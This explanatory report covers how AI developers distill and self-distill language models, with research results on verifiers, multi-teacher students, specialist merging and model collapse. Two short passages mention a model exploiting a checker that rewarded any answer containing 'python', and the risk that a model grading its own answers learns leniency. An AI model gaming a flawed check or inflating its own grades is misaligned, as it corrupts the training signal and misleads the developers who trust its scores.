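No US law prohibits distillation in general, and Anthropic calls it a widely used and legitimate method. The restrictions come mainly from contracts. Unauthorised distillation often breaks a developer's terms of use or licence, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models, although OpenAI also offers tools for authorised distillation, as the think tank CNAS (2026) points out. A contract binds only those who accept it, so it is a weak defence against a foreign company that buys access through a reseller. By mid-2026, the dispute had led to legislative proposals in Washington, according to Interconnected. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* instead proposes a legal route, in which frontier developers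 would sell training rights to vetted companies in the US and allied countries. Access could lag behind the newest models and exclude the most sensitive biological and cyber abilities. If no voluntary market developed, the government could require developers to offer such access in order to win major federal AI contracts. Sequoia invests in AI start-ups, which would be natural buyers of these rights.

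### Why open-weight teachers weaken the restrictions

All these measures depend on the developer controlling the computers that run the model. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, they can see its full traces and probabilities, and the developer cannot stop them by closing an account or recalling the copy. Other developers can also train on published datasets of traces, some with millions of examples, without running the teacher themselves.

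Developers can also use open-weight models to get around contracts legally. Sequoia Capital points out that Thinking Machines Lab could lawfully use Kimi K2.5's outputs to start training Inkling, whereas the terms for GPT and Claude would have prohibited this. If Kimi K2.5 had itself learned from Claude, some of Claude's abilities may have reached an American competitor through a Chinese model. Anthropic also accuses Zhipu of distilling the cyber abilities of leading American models. Because Zhipu releases open-weight models, one successful distillation campaign could help every developer that later learns from them.

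A closed developer's restrictions can therefore protect only what its model does better than the best open-weight teacher. That advantage can still be large, as on SWE-bench Pro, where Claude Fable 5 scored almost 30 points higher than Kimi K2.5. A follower could learn from Kimi how to solve many of the easier problems, but it would need another source for much of Claude's additional ability. The advantage shrinks whenever someone releases a stronger open-weight model.

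Developers could also lose access to new open-weight teachers. Sequoia cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting overseas access to advanced models, though they have announced no final policy. Developers elsewhere could keep using the versions they had already downloaded, but those would gradually fall behind the best new models.

### Replacing the teacher with paid experts

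Interconnected argues that a market for human data could replace what trailing developers now get by distilling American models. If they could no longer distill those models, they would pay for human data instead, and vendors would appear to sell it. Interconnected considers China's shortage of good data vendors a commercial problem that is far easier to solve than building the advanced lithography machines needed to make chips.

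This is plausible given the amount of work involved. At an hour per question, a thousand experts working 20 hours a week could solve all the questions in OpenThoughts3 in less than four weeks. At American prices, this would cost roughly $10 million, which a large Chinese developer could easily afford.

Speed and quality are harder to buy. Chinese data vendors still trail American ones, and poor quality has driven away at least one developer that Interconnected's writer visited. A vendor has to recruit specialists, teach them to write tasks and rubrics, and catch careless work before it reaches the model. More money can speed up recruitment, but the vendor still needs several rounds of work to learn which experts and kinds of task improve a model.

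The experts would also supply worked solutions rather than long reasoning traces. The follower would have to produce its own traces through reinforcement learning, using the experts' tasks and checks, which takes a large stock of tasks and long training runs, as it did for Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1. A developer that already has good verifiers and plenty of computing power could make the change fairly quickly, but one that had relied on Claude for both traces and tasks would have to build most of this from scratch.

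## When a student becomes better than its teacher

A model that exactly imitates its teacher can at best equal it. In practice, developers also discard wrong answers, combine several teachers, start from a stronger base model or continue with reinforcement learning, and any of these can make the student better than its teacher.

A student that perfectly imitates a mixture of teachers cannot beat the best of them. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) gives a short proof for a student trained on several teachers' answers to the same questions, with equal amounts from each. If the student copies the mixture perfectly, its score is the average of the teachers' scores, which cannot exceed the highest score. For example, if one teacher is right 60% of the time and another 40%, the student is right 50% of the time.

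### Keeping only the correct answers

Suppose a teacher model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. In 32 attempts, it has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.9³²) of solving the problem at least once. With 32 attempts at each of 1,000 such problems, it would produce about 3,200 correct answers, covering about 966 of the problems. If a perfect verifier discards the incorrect answers, the student trains only on correct ones, so it can learn to do better in a single attempt than its teacher.

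The teacher generated all of these answers but could not reliably identify the correct ones. That information came from the verifier, and ultimately from whoever wrote the answer key or the tests. Selecting correct answers helps little when most of the teacher's answers are already correct, which may be another reason why checking answers helped the OpenThoughts students so little.

Verifiers also make mistakes. The share of accepted answers that are correct is

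p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

where p is the teacher's success rate, f the share of wrong answers the verifier accepts, and m the share of right answers it rejects. If the verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers and never rejects a right one, a teacher with a 10% success rate gives 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.045), or about 69%. For a problem that the teacher solves only 1% of the time, the figure is 17%. The same small error rate therefore does the most damage on the hardest problems, where the student has the most to learn.

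*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) collects error rates from 58 studies of verifiers. The last two columns of the table show the results of applying the formula to three examples from the paper.

| Verifier for mathematics | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Accepted answers correct, teacher right 10% of the time | Accepted answers correct, teacher right 50% of the time |
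|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 0% | 10.4% | 100% | 100% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a trained scoring model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 77% | 97% |
| Language model as judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 22% | 71% |

Rejecting right answers mainly adds computation, because the developer can sample more attempts, but accepting wrong ones limits how good the training set can be. Even the poor judge in the last row would raise the share of correct answers from 10% to 22%, but a student that copied the accepted answers would still be wrong most of the time.

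A verifier's error rate can also change with the model that writes the answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, without an answer key, accepted 32% of a weak model's wrong answers and 83% of a stronger model's. A frontier developer therefore can't assume that a verifier that worked on its last model will work on the next.

Errors with a pattern are worse than random ones because a model can learn the pattern. In one surveyed experiment, a checker wrongly rewarded any answer containing the word "python". A model trained with this checker through reinforcement learning had an accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a sound checker. A single round of selection gives the student less opportunity to exploit such a flaw, but wrong answers that the checker accepts still enter its training set.

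Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a developer generally can't rely on what it observes during training to detect the wrong answers its verifier accepts. They propose auditing some of the answers separately. The verifier therefore limits what selection can achieve, and a developer needs another source of correct judgments to raise that limit.

An answer key can also add information directly. In *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing*, Goncharov, Vyazhev and colleagues (2026) trained three small students on DeepSeek V4's reasoning traces and tested them on held-out MMLU-Pro questions. When the teacher was wrong, they gave it the right answer and had it correct its reasoning, which raised the students' average from 51.6% to 52.5%. Adding 256 bare answers from the key to every 1,024 traces raised it to 55.1%, or to 57.2%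 with a better choice of questions. They did not test whether any student outperformed the teacher.

### Several teachers with different strengths

Suppose three teachers attempt three problems and each gets a different one wrong. Each teacher scores two out of three, but the majority answer is right every time. A student trained on all three teachers can give the majority answer if it generates text at a low temperature, which makes it nearly always pick its most likely token. The proof about averages doesn't apply to this student, because it doesn't give each answer as often as the teachers do.

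Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model can outperform the players it learns from, using chess games from the website Lichess. Models trained only on games between players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500 when sampled at a very low temperature, which favors the move most players would make. Weak players blunder in different positions, so the majority's move avoids many of their individual mistakes. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players, which the researchers link to a lack of variety in its games.

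In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a student on text from 100 simulated sources, each correct on only 20% of a set of invented facts. The student answered more than 80% of questions correctly. But the researchers had made the sources' errors independent, and real models tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier models acting as judges provide only about two independent votes.

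A student can surpass teachers that share misconceptions if each teacher writes mostly within its expertise. The student can also combine facts from different teachers. One might supply the name of a company's founder and another the founder's birthplace. On questions that required two facts no single teacher had, Abreu and colleagues' student scored 34%, compared with 20% for guesses based on which words occur together. It scored over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate fact first.

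Developers use the same idea when they train specialist models and merge them into one. The technical report *Motif 3* (2026) describes merging seven specialists by having each one score the student's answers in its own field. Motif's developers switched off the verifier's rewards for this step, so the student learned only from the specialists' scores.

In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) merged six specialists that had started from the same model. They first averaged the specialists' weights, then distilled on-policy, using questions that a specialist answered well and the original model did not.

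| Field | Original model | Specialist in that field | Merged student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 71.7 | 75.7 | 75.6 |
| Perception | 59.3 | 61.6 | 62.9 |
| Business tasks for agents | 72.9 | 74.6 | 74.3 |
| Business understanding | 76.9 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| General reasoning | 75.3 | 79.2 | 78.9 |
| Domain reasoning | 64.5 | 69.6 | 68.8 |

The student beat its teacher only in perception, by 1.3 points on private tests, but came within a point of the specialist in every other field. Its main advantage is that one model covers all six fields. Fine-tuning on the specialists' correct answers recovered only 10.7% of their average gain, compared with 97.0% for the full method, so selecting good answers is not always enough.

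Similarly, in *Simplifying and Improving On-Policy Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion* (2026), an image-generation student trained from four specialist teachers beat the original model on every reported measure while using 4 generation steps instead of 28. Some specialists still did better than the student on the measures they had trained for. In these mergers, each specialist supplies skills that the others lack, but a developer first needs data and rewards to train the specialists.

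### Errors that average out

A low temperature can also remove one teacher's random errors. For example, a teacher asked for the last two digits of 7 to the power 2026 might give the correct answer, 49, 40% of the time and three wrong answers 20% of the time each. A student that copies this teacher but always picks its most likely answer will always be right. The teacher would be too if it picked its answers the same way, so the student has not learned anything the teacher lacked. If the teacher's most common answer were 07, the student would always be wrong.

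Born-again networks are better evidence, because these students beat their teachers under the same test conditions. *Born-Again Neural Networks* (Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues, 2018) trained an image classifier, then trained a new network of the same design to match its probabilities. On CIFAR-100, which has images in 100 categories, the error rate fell from 18.25% for the teacher to 16.95% for the student with the smallest of four DenseNet designs, and from 16.87% to 16.00% with the largest. On the easier CIFAR-10, several students improved on their teachers, but the largest DenseNet student did slightly worse, with an error rate of 3.54% compared with its teacher's 3.37%.

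A language model also improved, with its perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts the next word) falling from 71.9 to 68.6. The student improved only when it learned from the real next words as well as the teacher's probabilities.

The students had no new images or text, so they must have made better use of the same data. Learning which categories look alike, as in the 2015 digit experiment, can't fully explain the improvement. When the researchers shuffled the probabilities of the wrong categories, the smallest DenseNet student still beat its teacher, with an error rate of 17.84%. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from the teacher's confidence on each image. Repeating the process helped for only a few generations.

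### Strong students with weak teachers

A student with a better base model may already know things its teacher does not. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by fine-tuning strong models on labels from much weaker ones. They measured the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

recovered share = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

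The ceiling is the score of the same strong model after fine-tuning on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. On chess puzzles, the share ranged from almost nothing with the weakest teachers to over 40% with teachers closer to the student's level. When predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. A weak model's judgments are therefore a poor replacement for human preference data, even when the student is strong.

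The strong model probably outperformed its weak teacher because it had learned most of what it needed in pretraining and the weak labels mainly indicated which task to perform. Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues also added a loss term that made the student more likely to keep its own predictions when they differed from the labels. With the weakest teacher and strongest student, this raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

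Training for too long lowered the recovered share, because students began to learn the teacher's errors. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the share on language tasks by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment required the correct labels. The setup may also overstate how well the method works, because the pretraining text already contained people's solutions to similar tasks, and human errors may be easier for a future model to imitate than a small model's errors were for these students.

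Later work mostly confirms these limits. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) finds that, in image recognition, the recovered share falls steadily as the gap between teacher and student grows. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student beats its teacher by at least the amount they disagree, but also warns against poor teachers and excessive training. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) treats the gain as drawing out knowledge the student already has, though its proofs cover only the first layer of a simple network.

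Imitating a weaker teacher can still make a strong student worse. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, began with a 7-billion-parameter student that scored 56.7% on the 2024 AIME and a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher that scored 51.3%. Ordinary on-policy distillation pulled the student down to about 50%. They then trained the student only on what reinforcement learning had changed in the teacher, by scoring each token as

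log(teacher's probability after reinforcement learning) − log(its probability before)

Suppose reinforcement learning raised the teacher's probability for a useful token from 0.2 to 0.4, and the student already gives it 0.6. Imitation would push the student down towards 0.4, but the new score is ln(0.4/0.2), or about +0.69, so training makes the token more likely. With this method, the student reached 63.1%. The extra information came from the verifier used in the teacher's reinforcement learning. The method requires the teacher's weights from before and after that training, so a follower cannot use it through an API that returns only text.

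### TraceForge

A developer that can see a teacher's answers but not its reasoning can have another model write the reasoning. *TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) did this with 5,000 examples of Claude Fable 5 working on coding tasks. A model trained on the reasoning of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max took each question and Fable's answer and wrote Qwen-style reasoning that led to that answer. The student was a 9-billion-parameter Qwen base model.

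| What the student trained on | HumanEval+ (programming) | MBPP+ (programming) |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's reasoning and answers | 64.6% | 52.4% |
| Qwen-style reasoning with Fable 5's answers | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max's reasoning and answers | 47.0% | 24.6% |

The student trained on rewritten reasoning beat the student trained on Fable's original reasoning, but it did not beat Fable, its teacher. Wang suspects that a familiar style is easier to learn, but did not test that explanation separately.

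The evidence is also weak, because Wang trained each student only once and the scores varied a lot during training. The student trained with Fable's own reasoning scored 66.5% on HumanEval+ at one checkpoint and 33.5% at a later one. If the result holds up, hiding a model's reasoning protects less than its developer might hope. Fable supplied the answers and Qwen3.8-Max supplied the style of reasoning, so the student combined information from two stronger models.

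### Claude Sonnet and further training

Lambert gives a commercial example on Interconnects. Anthropic's mid-sized model, Claude Sonnet, was once ahead of its larger model, Claude Opus, and he attributes much of this to distillation from internal versions of Opus. He thinks the model was Sonnet 3.5. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already written in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025 that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training 3.5 Sonnet. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*, the rumour was that Anthropic had used synthetic data from an unreleased Opus 3.5.

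Amodei's denial carries more weight because he has direct knowledge of the training, while Lambert was drawing an inference from outside. A smaller model can overtake a larger one through better data or training methods, without learning from it. The example would count as a student passing its teacher only if Lambert had a different version of Sonnet in mind and was right about how Anthropic trained that version.

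In a better-documented case, Inkling beat one of its teachers, Kimi K2.5, on three of the four tests compared earlier, though by only 0.8 to 3.6 points. Inkling had its own base model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of reinforcement learning. Inkling's pretraining data and the tasks and checks used in reinforcement learning both added information that Kimi's text did not contain.

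## How a frontier developer makes training data from its own models

A frontier developer has no stronger model to copy, but its own model performs better with help such as more time, a hint or the error message from a failed attempt. The developer can save the outputs the model produces with this help and train it to produce similar ones without it. This is called self-distillation. The improved model can then produce the next round of training data.

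### Generate, check, train, repeat

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, described an early version of this loop for language models. They needed a pretrained model, a set of questions with known answers, and about ten worked examples to show the model what reasoning should look like. Each round has five steps:

1. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer to every question.
2. The developer keeps the reasoning that ended in a right answer.
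3. For each question the model got wrong, the developer gives it the answer as a hint and asks for reasoning that leads there.
4. The developer removes the hints and fine-tunes the original model on all the reasoning that reached a right answer.
5. The fine-tuned model starts the next round.

The hints keep the loop from stalling on questions the model always gets wrong, which would otherwise contribute no training text. A model that always answers 07 to the problem about 7 to the power 2026 might work backwards from the hint, 49, see that the remainder has to be 2, and write correct steps. It might also write nonsense that ends in 49, and STaR would keep that too, because it checks only the final answer.

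Zelikman and colleagues tested STaR on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, using 9,741 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. GPT-J scored 36.6% with only the worked examples, 60.0% after fine-tuning on bare answers and 72.5% after STaR. A fine-tuned model 30 times as large scored 73.0%. STaR used questions written by crowd workers but did not need people to write the reasoning.

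STaR draws on an older method called expert iteration, in which a fast "apprentice" model learns by playing against itself. A slower "expert" gives feedback on the apprentice's play, and the apprentice trains to imitate the expert. The improved apprentice then becomes the new expert. STaR uses a fixed answer key in place of the expert.

### The gap between producing and checking answers

The loop adds something only if the check favors right answers over wrong ones. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this condition into a quantity that a developer can measure. Let J(f) be the average score of model f on a task. A verifier g, which may be the same model, gives each answer y to a question x a score u. The developer then changes how often each answer appears in the training set:

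f_g(y | x) ∝ f(y | x) · w(u(x, y))

The function w turns the score into a weight, in the simplest case 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones. The generation–verification gap is the improvement that this weighting produces:

gap(f, g) = J(f_g) − J(f)

If the next model scores at most ε below the weighted answers it was trained on, it improves on the current model by at least gap(f, g) − ε.

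Suppose a model is right 40% of the time, and 64% of the answers its verifier accepts are right. The gap between the two is 24 points. If the verifier accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap is zero, however many answers the developer samples.

The formula requires only that the model's approval go with correctness more often than not. This is a weaker condition than the one people often state, that the model must be better at judging than at answering. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses a simpler definition, in which the verifier picks one of several answers and a gap exists if its pick is right more often than a single attempt.

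Song and colleagues had open models write 128 answers to each question and grade them. They measured the gap in accuracy between the answers a model graded highly and all its answers. On school mathematics, models with about half a billion parameters had almost no gap, even though they solved some of the problems. Among larger models, the gap as a share of the model's error rate grew with pretraining computation, at least when the model reasoned before grading.

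How much a model gained from grading its own answers depended as much on the task as on the model's size. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model answered 41% of trivia questions correctly, and filtering its answers by its own grades added less than 0.3 points. A model that can't answer a trivia question has little chance of grading an answer to it correctly. The same model solved only 9% of small sudoku puzzles, but the same method raised that by 17 points. Smaller Qwen2 models gained nothing on the puzzles, although checking a sudoku is much easier than solving one.

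When Song and colleagues paired different models, a stronger verifier widened the gap and a stronger answering model narrowed it, because the remaining errors were harder to spot. A developer whose model improves at answering but not at judging will therefore run out of training signal. The study used 2024 models that did not write long reasoning traces, so the gap sizes are out of date, but the definition and the warning about facts still apply.

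### Spending more computation on each problem

The cheapest way to get a better teacher is to have the model try a problem many times and take its most common answer. DeepSeek's R1-Zero gained almost nine points on the 2024 AIME this way. A developer could train a model on its own majority answers, even for questions that have no answer key. This works only where the most common answer is usually right, and it stops helping once the model gives the majority answer nearly every time.

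A developer can also use a model's slower mode of answering to improve its faster one. Qwen3 models have an optional thinking mode, which writes a long reasoning trace before the answer. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) had a student model answer with thinking off while a frozen copy with thinking on scored every token. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter students became considerably better at competition mathematics with thinking off, but improved little with thinking on, the mode in which they perform best.

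### Showing the teacher the answer

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, gave the teacher information that the student lacks. Both are the same model. The student sees only the problem and writes an attempt of up to 1,024 tokens. The teacher sees the problem and a worked solution, and reads the student's attempt without writing anything. At each position, the developer compares the two sets of next-token probabilities and trains the student towards the teacher's. In the version that uses only the tokens the student wrote, each token's score is

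log p(token | problem, solution, text so far) − log p(token | problem, text so far)

If the student wrongly writes that 2026 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, a teacher given the correct solution should assign "1" a low probability, and the token gets a negative score. The teacher and student differed far more on stylistic words than on mathematical symbols, so Zhao and colleagues capped how much any one token could contribute.

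With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this method beat GRPO on every competition test used after the same number of updates, even though GRPO's attempts could be up to 16,000 tokens long. Within 100 updates, more than half of GRPO's batches contained no difference in reward, so the model learned nothing from them. The method still needs worked solutions from a person or a model.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model as student and teacher. The teacher also receives the error message or failed test from the student's attempt, along with one of the student's successful attempts at the same problem if there is one. In the paper's example, the model writes a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." When the model processes its code again with this feedback, it lowers the probability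 of the few tokens that set the end of the range and barely changes the probabilities of the rest. A pass-or-fail reward would have penalised every token equally.

On held-out questions in undergraduate science and tool use, the method averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. On 131 programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 48.8% with the method and 41.2% with GRPO. The programming result is weaker evidence of general ability because the model appears to have trained on the same problems, with half of the tests held back.

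The student ended up better than its original teacher. Hübotter and colleagues let the teacher improve too by slowly updating it with the student's weights. The best accuracy during training was 48.8% with a frozen teacher and 50.6% with one that could move only slightly from its starting point. When the teacher copied the student's weights after every update, the best accuracy was 36.1%, and training eventually broke down. The method also depends on a capable model. Its advantage over GRPO grew with model size in the Qwen3 family, but a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the older Qwen2.5 family did worse with it than with GRPO.

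Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, used a version of this idea to train its Composer 2.5 model. As Lambert describes it, a judge checks the agent's work against a list of common bugs. When it finds one, it inserts a hint at that point, and the model trains towards what it would have written with the hint.

A model that knows the answer is not always a good teacher, because it can evidently get back to the right answer without noticing where the student went wrong. Qiu and Agarwal found that giving a 4-billion-parameter model a worked solution raised its success on very hard problems from 1% to 64%. But when they asked models of three sizes whether a partial solution was sound so far, the models flagged only 13% to 26% of the flawed ones, even when given the worked solution.

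The teacher also has information that the student lacks. Suppose an opening line could lead to two valid solutions. A teacher shown one solution favours factorising next, while a teacher shown the other favours substituting. A student trained on both learns to do each half the time, which may make it less decisive than before. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that, under forward KL, the best a student can do is match this average. The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) describes another problem. A teacher given the answer stops expressing hesitation, and a student that copies its confidence may stop doing the checking that long reasoning depends on. The review rates the final answer alone as the riskiest thing to show a teacher.

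In Qiu and Agarwal's most damaging result, the teacher was in thinking mode and the student was not. Students with 4 billion parameters did 15 points better when their teacher had seen only the problem than when it had also seen the worked solution, and students with 8 billion parameters did 9 points better. Much of the apparent benefit of the solution may therefore come from the thinking mode. This explanation fits the results of Hübotter and colleagues less well, because their teacher starts as the same model as the student and differs mainly in having seen the feedback.

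### Merging specialist copies

Reinforcement learning in one field tends to wear away skills that a model gained in another. Many developers now train a separate copy for each field and combine the copies at the end. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, studied the usual way of combining them, multi-teacher on-policy distillation, which has three stages:

1. The developer fine-tunes one model on examples from every field.
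2. Copies of that model become specialists, each through reinforcement learning in its own field.
3. The model from the first stage becomes the student. It answers a mixture of problems, the specialist in the relevant field scores every token, and the student trains towards that specialist's probabilities.

They compared this with other ways of covering mathematics, instruction following and software engineering in a single 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The last column gives the average share of the specialists' gains that each method kept. That average includes a second instruction-following test not shown in the table.

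| Method | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | IFBench (instructions) | SWE-bench Verified | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.4 | 54.5 | 42.7 | 35.8 | 0% |
| Separate specialists | 54.8 | 63.7 | 78.4 | 51.2 | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning on all fields together | 52.7 | 63.8 | 75.0 | 48.8 | 88% |
| Reinforcement learning on one field after another | 48.5 | 61.9 | 77.1 | 47.8 | 78% |
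| Fine-tuning on the specialists' text | 51.6 | 63.4 | 81.0 | 45.8 | 82% |
| Combining the specialists' weights (best version) | 49.4 | 64.0 | 78.2 | 48.8 | 86% |
| MOPD | 51.5 | 65.3 | 77.9 | 50.4 | 94% |

MOPD performed slightly better. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites another study in which carefully tuned fine-tuning on the specialists' text matched MOPD, and combining the weights recovered most of the gain. The organisational benefit may matter more. Separate teams can train specialists at the same time, and if one run fails, the others can continue.

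The merged model sometimes outperforms the specialist models that taught it. MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, did so on five of seven tests, by 0.2 to 1.8 points. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), Xiaomi's training signal combined the specialist's score for each token with a reward for the outcome, so the merged model could learn from more than the specialists' scores.

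When Ma and colleagues replaced the mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B, a much larger and better model from outside the group, the student's score on the 2026 AIME fell to 51.6%, below where it had started. With a different form of the loss, it fell to 0.4%. At the start of training, Qwen3-235B's probabilities were about five times as far from the student's as the specialist's were. Alibaba avoided this problem with its small Qwen3 models by first fine-tuning them on the large model's text. A frontier developer has an advantage because it can train all its teachers from the same starting model.

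Merging passes on skills more easily than facts. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026), student models taught an invented procedure got more than 95% of answers right. When the answers depended on invented facts that only the teacher had, the students never got above about 30%. The teacher gave the right digits high probability, but the students kept spreading their probability over several candidates. A developer that wants to add new facts to every copy probably has to put them in ordinary training text.

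### Feedback against written principles

A model can also replace the people who judge answers. The earliest large-scale example is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic described in 2022 and used for its early Claude models. People write a list of principles, called the constitution, which includes questions such as whether an answer encourages violence. Lambert describes a first stage in which the model answers a prompt, then criticises and rewrites its answer several times, each time against a principle picked from the list. The developer fine-tunes the model on the final versions. In the second stage, a model reads two answers and some of the principles and chooses the better answer. These choices replace human preference judgments in reinforcement learning.

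The teacher here is the same model given a principle, so the method depends on the model recognizing bad answers that it would still write. Models also tend to favor their own writing when judging answers, which matters most when the same model writes and judges them. In later studies cited by Lambert, the best results came from having people judge the hard comparisons and a model judge most of the others.

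Developers have since moved from general principles to a separate rubric for each prompt, and models can also write these rubrics. Lambert quotes one set of instructions that specifies 7 to 20 weighted items per rubric, with negative weights for common mistakes.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on that model, describes training without a separate scoring model for tasks that have no automatic check. DeepSeek previously trained such a model on large numbers of human judgments. Now the model grades its own attempts against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its grading along with its answers. DeepSeek says this needs only a minimal set of human annotations. If grading improves as fast as answering, the gap that Song and colleagues described need not close. But a model that learns to grade its own work could also learn to be lenient, which the few human annotations are partly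 meant to prevent.

### What developers say they do

Developers publish the least about how they use large unreleased models to train the ones they sell, which is what outsiders most want to know. Google is fairly open about it. Hugging Face's overview quotes the report on Gemma 3, a family of small open-weight models, which credits "knowledge distillation from a large IT [instruction-tuned] teacher". Hugging Face infers that Google trained Gemma 4 in a similar way.

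In most of the other recipes published in 2026, the teachers are no bigger than the student. DeepSeek-V4's developers replaced a stage of mixed reinforcement learning entirely with on-policy distillation from specialists. The South Korean company Upstage merged twelve specialists with 250 billion parameters each, according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). They don't all fit on the processors together, so Upstage loaded one at a time, swapping in whichever the next problem needed. GLM-5's developers used an earlier version of the model as the teacher to restore abilities that later training had damaged. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2 was also merged from specialists, according to *MOPD-Router* (2026).

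These reports come mostly from developers of open-weight models. They are good evidence that self-distillation is now routine among developers just behind the frontier, but only indirect evidence of what Anthropic or OpenAI does.

Accounts of synthetic text in pretraining are less complete. The usual approach is to give a model a real document and have it write a clearer explanation of the contents, or an exercise with a solution. The document supplies the facts, so the model is less likely to invent them. In 2024, Song and colleagues called mixing human and synthetic text standard practice, and Alibaba did it for Qwen2.5-Math. Microsoft left model-written text out of pretraining for MAI-Thinking-1 and still produced a strong model, so the practice can't be essential. DeepSeek filtered mass-produced and templated pages out of V4's web data, citing the risk of model collapse.

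### Model collapse

Model collapse is the gradual loss of variety, and eventually of accuracy, when each generation of a model trains on the output of the one before. In the simplest example, the model is a bell curve fitted to the heights of 100 people, using their average and their variance, which measures how spread out they are. Each later generation is a new curve fitted only to 100 artificial heights drawn from the previous curve.

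A sample is on average a little less spread out around its own mean than the curve it came from. With n heights in each sample and a true variance of V, the expected variance after k generations is

Vₖ = V · (1 − 1/n)ᵏ

With 100 heights per generation, on average 37% of the variance remains after 100 generations and less than 1% after 500. Very tall and very short people disappear first. The standard correction, dividing by n − 1 instead of n, stops the average variance from shrinking, but random errors still build up over the generations, and the curve almost certainly narrows to a point eventually.

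Something similar happens to rare facts and phrases. A phrase that makes up 1% of a text has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 100 phrases from it. A model that learned only from a sample without the phrase would never produce it, so later models trained on its output couldn't learn it.

The main reply is that developers don't throw away their old data. Suppose the original 100 heights stay in the training set and each generation adds 100 artificial ones. The batch added in generation k is then only one part in k of the total, and the expected variance becomes

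Vₖ = V · (1 − 1/n)(1 − 1/4n)(1 − 1/9n) … (1 − 1/k²n)

The losses shrink so quickly that their total stays small. With 100 heights in each batch, the variance levels off at 98.4% of its original value, even though real heights eventually make up a tiny share of the data. The drawback is that the training set grows with every generation.

Lambert calls collapse an outdated worry. He says it happens when a single model trains on its own unfiltered output, and that developers avoid it by mixing in human data, using several different teachers, removing duplicates and filtering for quality. The arithmetic supports his central point. But accumulation only preserves what the original data contained. In the example, the expected variance never rises above V, whereas a frontier developer wants its model to learn something new.

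### Lost variety and plateaus

Rejecting wrong answers can add new information to the training data, but it also makes a model's answers less varied. Song and colleagues had models answer school mathematics problems and grade their own answers, then trained them on the ones they accepted, and repeated the process. The gap in accuracy between the accepted answers and all the answers fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. After training, the models were more likely to solve a problem when given a few attempts, but less likely when given many. They probably rejected some rare but correct answers along with the wrong ones, and on some questions settled on a wrong answer.

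Self-distillation can make a model's output less varied too. When Hübotter and colleagues also showed the teacher the student's failed attempt, the teacher stayed closer to that attempt, the student's choices became much less varied, and its accuracy fell from 48.3% to 44.5%. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that loops like STaR often harm a model's calibration, the match between how confident it is and how often it is right.

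Plateaus also occur with the newer methods. In Qiu and Agarwal's audit, repeated training made student models succeed more often on problems within their reach, but they remained unreliable on problems that the starting model had failed in every screening attempt.

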